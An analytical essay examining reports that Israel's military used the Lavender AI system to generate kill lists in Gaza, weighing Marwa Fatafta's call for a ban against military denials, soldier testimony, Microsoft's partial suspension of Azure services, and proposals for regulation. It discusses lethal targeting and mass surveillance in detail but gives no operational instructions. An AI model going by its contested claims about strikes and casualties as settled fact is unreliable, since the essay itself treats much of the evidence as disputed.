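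The weakest part of the reply is the 2024 denial that the army uses AI to predict who is a terrorist. In the lecture that Human Rights Watch studied, a serving officer presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the army had already used in Gaza. The 2026 wording is easier to defend, but it addresses a charge that Fatafta does not make, since she accepts that a person approves each strike. A directive requiring independent examination also does not show how long officers spent on it in October 2023. The military could settle much of the dispute by publishing review times, rejection rates and the results of its sample.

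### Elliott's attempt to reconcile the accounts

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, argued in Opinio Juris in April 2024 that the military's and the officers' accounts largely fit together. Both sides agree that the software gathers data on people and that a human then approves the target, and he noted that the military had not explicitly denied the 20-second review. In his view, the military was describing what the tools were designed to do and how targeting is supposed to work. He thought the officers were describing how their colleagues used the tools in the first weeks of the war, when software built to give analysts a starting point became a way to validate targets.

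Elliott does not condemn the tools themselves. He writes that Lavender might work like a specialized search engine if there were enough analysts to investigate each of the 37,000 people. But he argues that "data aggregation is not 'analysis'", and that killing someone solely because of a loosely defined match would be reckless and criminal.

Elliott supports his reading with the army's own figures of 3,600 targets in 100 hours, or 36 an hour, at the start of the air campaign. Mimran, the former government adviser, had put the number of military lawyers at no more than about 50, and Elliott guessed that ten of them might have been reviewing targets at any one time. He found it implausible that so few lawyers could review that many targets carefully.

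The arithmetic is weaker evidence than he suggests. Ten lawyers sharing 36 targets an hour would have about 17 minutes for each. By the army's other count, 2,687 targets in the first five days, they would have about 27 minutes. Some of those targets were probably known sites that somebody had examined before the war. The timing is a bigger problem because, by the officers' account, general approval to use Lavender's lists came after the first 100 hours. The pace in those hours therefore cannot show how carefully anyone reviewed the lists.

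A former US military lawyer named Cox criticized the article in its comments section. He had reviewed thousands of targeting files. He said that review by a lawyer is good practice but not always feasible in a large war, and that trained commanders can apply the law without one. He also objected that Elliott was making grave accusations based on anonymous sources whose reliability he could not assess. Elliott answered that Israel cites legal review as evidence that its strikes are lawful, so the quality of that review is a fair question. He thought the sources were credible partly because the military's statements matched much of what they said.

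### The testimony in "NAZA"

Abraham and Szor (2026) added more witnesses in their film *‘NAZA’*. They say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years and concealed their identities. Several described approving strikes. Reiff (2026), in *‘NAZA’ is a blistering indictment of Israel’s deep moral rot*, reports that one soldier said there were "no Arab haters" on his team, whose members had together authorized the killing of hundreds if not thousands of Palestinians. The interviewees said they had not seen anyone refuse an order.

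Critics question whether such people were in a position to approve anything. Zlochin (2026) argues in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* that intelligence officers only assess targets and the civilians around them, and that strike planners, commanders and the air force then decide whether to attack. He writes that around 100 military lawyers were in place within hours of the 7 October attack to review proposed strikes. The military makes the same objection about the film's interviewees. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that they included people who had worked in operations and on final authorization. The directors likewise write on the film's Hebrew website, *נז״א*, that the 24 interviewees came from intelligence and fire operations.

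The objection has some force against the Lavender report too, because an analyst who spends 20 seconds on a name may not be the last person to look at it. But later stages protect a wrongly marked man only if someone checks again who he is. A planner choosing a bomb or a lawyer weighing expected deaths may simply accept the analyst's judgment.

One officer in the film told Abraham and Szor that in hundreds of cases he knew in real time that a family was going about its normal life, with a television on or a baby crying, and gave the clearance to bomb. Asked why, he said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." His account describes a failure other than automation bias or a lack of information.

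## Ban or regulate: what Fatafta asks of governments and companies

A more careful review would not have helped the families the officer described in "NAZA", because he already knew they were at home. Fatafta objects to the software's purpose as well as its errors, so she wants a ban instead of better safeguards. In their May 2024 Access Now article, she and Leufer called on all governments to ban target-generation systems such as Lavender, along with predictive policing and biometric mass surveillance.

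### Predictive policing carried into war

Fatafta and Leufer group these technologies because they see the same technique in all of them. Police forces use software to predict which children might commit a crime or join a gang, and to decide where to send extra officers. In their view, the Israeli army does much the same when it uses software to pick out suspected Hamas members and buildings Hamas may be using. They call its targeting software "merely the apex" of predictive policing.

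The comparison with predictive policing works well for how the software learns, because in both cases the authorities supply records of people they already suspected, so old suspicions shape the new list. It is weaker for what the software predicts, because a policing forecast concerns crimes that nobody has committed yet, whereas Lavender estimates whether a man already belongs to an armed group, which every army fighting such a group needs to know. But membership may not make him a lawful target. In *Gaza, Artificial Intelligence, and Kill Lists* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the lawyers Lisa Wiese and Charlotte Langer explain that if Hamas fighters do not count as combatants, which is disputed, an army may attack them only while they take an active part in hostilities, which a man asleep at home is not doing.

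Fatafta and Leufer appeal to dignity to condemn even a correct score. They argue that "reducing human beings to statistical data points" does grave harm whether the system fails or works as intended. But this objection would also apply to inferences people make by hand. Intelligence officers have always inferred membership from phone contacts and addresses, and Wiese and Langer consider Lavender's approach much like the older procedure, only faster.

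Fatafta's best answer is the number of people involved. An analyst usually starts with a suspect, while Lavender scores almost everyone in Gaza. In June 2026 she told the podcast Computer Says Maybe that Israel had turned Palestinians into data as individuals and as a society, including whom they talk to and how. But she does not say at what point inference from data becomes dehumanizing, which anyone drafting a ban would have to decide.

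She and Leufer also want to abolish the "surveillance infrastructure, biometric databases, and other 'peacetime tools'" that supply the targeting software. This makes practical sense, because an army that keeps the data can write another scoring program. But it is a much larger demand than a ban on Lavender, and they do not explain which surveillance a state could still use against armed groups.

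### The export argument

Fatafta told il manifesto that technologies used in each Gaza war are then exported, with their use in battle serving as an endorsement. She added that the former Unit 8200 commander behind Lavender wanted to make such systems mainstream. According to Computer Says Maybe, she told the audience in Mexico City that many tools used to watch borders and airports and to attack journalists had come from the Israeli army "after being tested on Palestinian bodies". This is her main argument that the ban also concerns people outside the region.

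There is better evidence that the method is spreading than that Israel has exported Lavender. Neither the interview nor Fatafta's articles name a buyer for Lavender or the Gospel. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes other armies adopting tools of their own. In 2025 British forces in Estonia tested a prototype called Project ASGARD, which its backers said could cut the time from finding a target to striking it from hours or days to minutes. In the campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, American forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, together with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets.

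A government can refuse to license the sale of Israeli software, but export controls do little to stop another army from building its own version. If the method spreads mainly because other armies copy it, an international ban would address the danger better than controls on Israel's exports.

### From a letter to Google to a joint statement

Fatafta's organisation initially asked much less of companies than she asked of governments. On 16 May 2024, a week after the article, Access Now sent an open letter to Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to Access Now's *Hey Google*, the organisation wanted Google to disclose how Israeli authorities used its technology and what it had done to avoid contributing to abuses. The letter covered Project Nimbus, the $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government.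 Fatafta said Google could no longer carry on "business as usual" with such a client.

Requests of this kind have achieved little. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wrote to Google and Amazon about Nimbus in late 2024. According to EFF's *Google and Amazon* (2026), Amazon ignored its letters, and Google repeatedly promised a response but had not given a meaningful one after more than a year and a half.

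In an October 2025 Al-Shabaka brief on Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir, Fatafta recommended outside pressure on the companies through divestment, sanctions, lawsuits and alliances with dissenting tech workers. She noted that Google and OpenAI had dropped their voluntary commitments against military AI. Israel had signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty while reports of its targeting software were emerging. The founding treaty of the International Criminal Court covers only individuals, so prosecutors could charge an executive but not a company. Fatafta called for "binding regulation" of military AI in the brief but did not repeat the demand for a ban on target generation.

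The *Joint statement on AI in warfare*, which Access Now wrote with Amnesty International and published on 15 June 2026, again demanded a stop. It had more than 200 signatories at first and now lists 137 organisations and 165 individuals, including dozens of Google and OpenAI employees. On the podcast, Fatafta said the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military use of the company's AI had prompted the statement. She thought people who celebrated Anthropic as "the good guys" had overlooked how little control a company keeps after it signs a military contract.

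The signatories ask three things of technology companies, and only one of them has an end date.

| What companies should refuse | Until when |
|---|---|
| Contracts with militaries or armed groups that may be violating international law | No end date |
| Decision-support systems for the kill chain and human targeting, including target generation and remote biometric surveillance | No end date |
| Decision-support systems for non-lethal military purposes, including language models | Until there is genuine accountability, meaningful human control, oversight and transparency |

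They also ask states to stop using AI in military targeting and to disclose how they use it in hostilities. Fatafta went further on the podcast, saying companies should not enter into military contracts "full stop". Under the written demand, a company could still work for an army with no suspected violations, but not on targeting.

Lethal and non-lethal uses of translation software are hard to separate. The software can serve a hospital or an office, but Fatafta said that Israel used Microsoft's cloud and AI tools to store, transcribe and translate millions of hours of intercepted Palestinian calls, which then fed its targeting systems. She doubts that software trained mostly on other languages can handle the Gazan dialect, and she noted that automatic translation has in other cases turned the Arabic word for "martyr" into "terrorist". A translation tool used this way is part of the kill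 chain, so the unconditional refusal should apply, but the company selling the tool may be unable to tell that it is being used this way.

### Why a human in the loop does not satisfy her

Fatafta's objection to human review is more about the technology's purpose than the reviewers' competence. She said on the podcast that AI in the kill chain "is designed to accelerate and escalate violence", so neither adding a human nor improving the data can make the targeting lawful. The joint statement also argues that speed and routine can turn any review into a rubber stamp, as the officers' accounts of Lavender suggest happened there.

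This is partly a prediction about how armies behave. An army buys the software to find targets faster, and careful review takes back much of the time saved, so commanders have a reason to cut the review short. This is one reason a written requirement for human approval may fail in wartime. Such a requirement might still work if the army limited how many targets an analyst may approve in a day and required evidence for each one. The signatories leave some room for this because they reject such fixes "at present", while Fatafta put no time limit on her rejection.

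### Microsoft as a test of company responsibility

In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said it had so far found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It had interviewed dozens of employees, studied documents and hired an outside firm to help. It confirmed that it sold software, engineering help, its Azure cloud service and AI services, including translation, to the Israeli defence ministry. But it acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a government cloud supplied by other companies. Fatafta raised this limitation in Mexico City a few weeks later.

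On 6 August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. According to the summary of its report in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026), the system had been running since 2022 and captured millions of calls a day. According to leaked documents, 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were held in the Netherlands, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to the unit. Intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to prepare airstrikes and identify targets.

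Microsoft then hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some services to one unit of the ministry. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not allow customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, but he did not say that the unit had used it to kill anyone.

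In her brief, Fatafta calls the suspension "minimal," which is fair, since most of the business continued. She also says Microsoft admitted that its technology was complicit in practices that broke its terms of service. That overstates what Smith conceded, because he confirmed only parts of the reporting and said the review was still under way.

The suspension may have done little to stop the surveillance. Within days of the Guardian's August report, Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands. Sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to a Guardian article quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

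EFF reported that it, Access Now, Amnesty and others wrote to Microsoft again on 7 May 2026, asking the company to publish its findings and suspend business linked to serious abuses. The head of Microsoft Israel left at about the same time, after headquarters investigated the subsidiary's work with the ministry, according to Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. The ministry remains a customer. Microsoft's final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, reports no change in the factual findings. In it, the company promises stricter reviews before national security contracts and new ways for employees to raise concerns.

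The Microsoft case supports Fatafta's view that companies cannot be left to check themselves. Microsoft's first review missed a problem that journalists exposed three months later, and Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information the company could not access. But Microsoft cut off services during the war, which counts against her claim on the podcast that companies have no leverage after they sign a military contract. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty, who appeared with her, said companies have leverage and should use it. Microsoft could withdraw its service but could not prevent a rival from taking over the work, which is a good argument for a rule that binds every supplier.

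The case provides much less evidence about Lavender. The Associated Press found that intelligence processed on Azure could be cross-checked with Israel's in-house targeting systems, according to Arab News' *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (2025). An intelligence officer told the agency that intercepted calls were among the factors in Lavender's scores, The Decoder reports. A connection is therefore plausible, but no public evidence establishes that Lavender ran on Azure or that a call stored there raised anyone's score. The investigators examined only Microsoft's business records, not the ministry's files.

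Fatafta's brief goes beyond this evidence when it says the targeting systems depend on technology from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir. Palantir says the Israeli systems are independent of its technology and existed before it announced its partnership with the ministry in 2024.

### Does existing law already cover Lavender?

In their Verfassungsblog article, Wiese and Langer argue that people and states remain responsible when AI is used in targeting. Developers must choose training data that does not teach the system to mark civilians, commanders must supervise its use, and operators must do everything feasible to verify each target. The state is responsible for all of them and owes compensation when its forces break the law. An officer's decision to give up control to the software may itself be a violation. The two lawyers accept that a system like Lavender makes violations more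 likely, but they conclude that existing rules can deal with it.

The joint statement replies in part that the tools' opacity could make it impossible to attribute responsibility for errors. Yet its signatories also want people who use AI to commit international crimes held criminally responsible, which assumes that a court can identify them. Fatafta gives a stronger reply in her 2025 brief, arguing that governments protect the companies involved. She cites the American sanctions on Francesca Albanese, a UN special rapporteur who had reported on corporate complicity. But a ban would face the same enforcement problem, because the governments that fail to enforce the present law would have to enforce the new one.

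Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, take a position between these two. They see a dangerous "accountability chasm" but want judges to close it by adapting the existing rules on commanders' responsibility for their subordinates and on helping others commit crimes.

### Could states agree on responsible use?

Many governments prefer common standards to a ban. The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024) affirmed that international law applies to military AI and stressed its "responsible application". In December 2025 the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on military AI, the United Nations reported, with Israel and the United States among those against. The American delegation warned of a path towards "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose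 UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Klare (2026) reported in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the first exchange took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026.

Fatafta said in Access Now's press release for the joint statement that the violence in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran "shatters any claim" that armies can deploy these systems responsibly or consistently within the law. The evidence from Gaza, though, concerns only one army and the orders it was given.

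She also said on the podcast that she saw no state willing to discuss military AI, though states were meeting in Geneva that week to discuss it. Her frustration is easier to understand because the meeting was an informal exchange that could decide little, and the treaty debate has concentrated on weapons that select and attack targets themselves, which leaves out Lavender.

Human Rights Watch proposes a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. It would last until states ensure, among other things, that people can understand the systems and review their output at a manageable pace. The organisation also argues that time pressure does not excuse an army for skipping precautions if the army created that pressure by choosing faster software.

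In practice, Human Rights Watch's proposal is closer to Fatafta's than it looks. One of its conditions is that targeting systems must not use data gathered in violation of human rights. Lavender depends on surveillance of nearly the whole population of Gaza, so it would probably fail that condition however carefully officers reviewed its list. Human Rights Watch might allow a future system built on lawfully gathered data, but Fatafta would still oppose it.

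Fatafta has little confidence that governments would enforce even modest rules. On the podcast she called for clear labelling of technology sold for military use, followed by export controls, but said governments already break their own laws to arm their friends. She hoped accountability would take "a few years, maybe a decade, maybe two".

### The case for systems that protect civilians

Wiese and Langer argue that well-designed software could identify protected civilian buildings faster and more accurately than officers can, and help plan more precise strikes. Andersin likewise concludes that facial recognition can make identification more accurate and help armies obey the law, depending on the conditions in which they use it.

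Fatafta has two replies. The first is that scoring people for attack is morally objectionable even if the scores are accurate. The second, which the joint statement makes in general terms, is that AI has made warfare more destructive in practice, despite promises of precision. Both are strong objections to Lavender.

These arguments are much weaker against software that cannot propose a target. For example, a program could compare each planned strike with a current map of hospitals and shelters and warn the commander if one is too close. It would not score people or add anything to the target list, yet the joint statement's demand that states halt AI in military targeting would appear to cover it. Fatafta and her co-authors do not discuss such a tool in the 2024 article or the joint statement, so they give no reason an army should have to switch it off.
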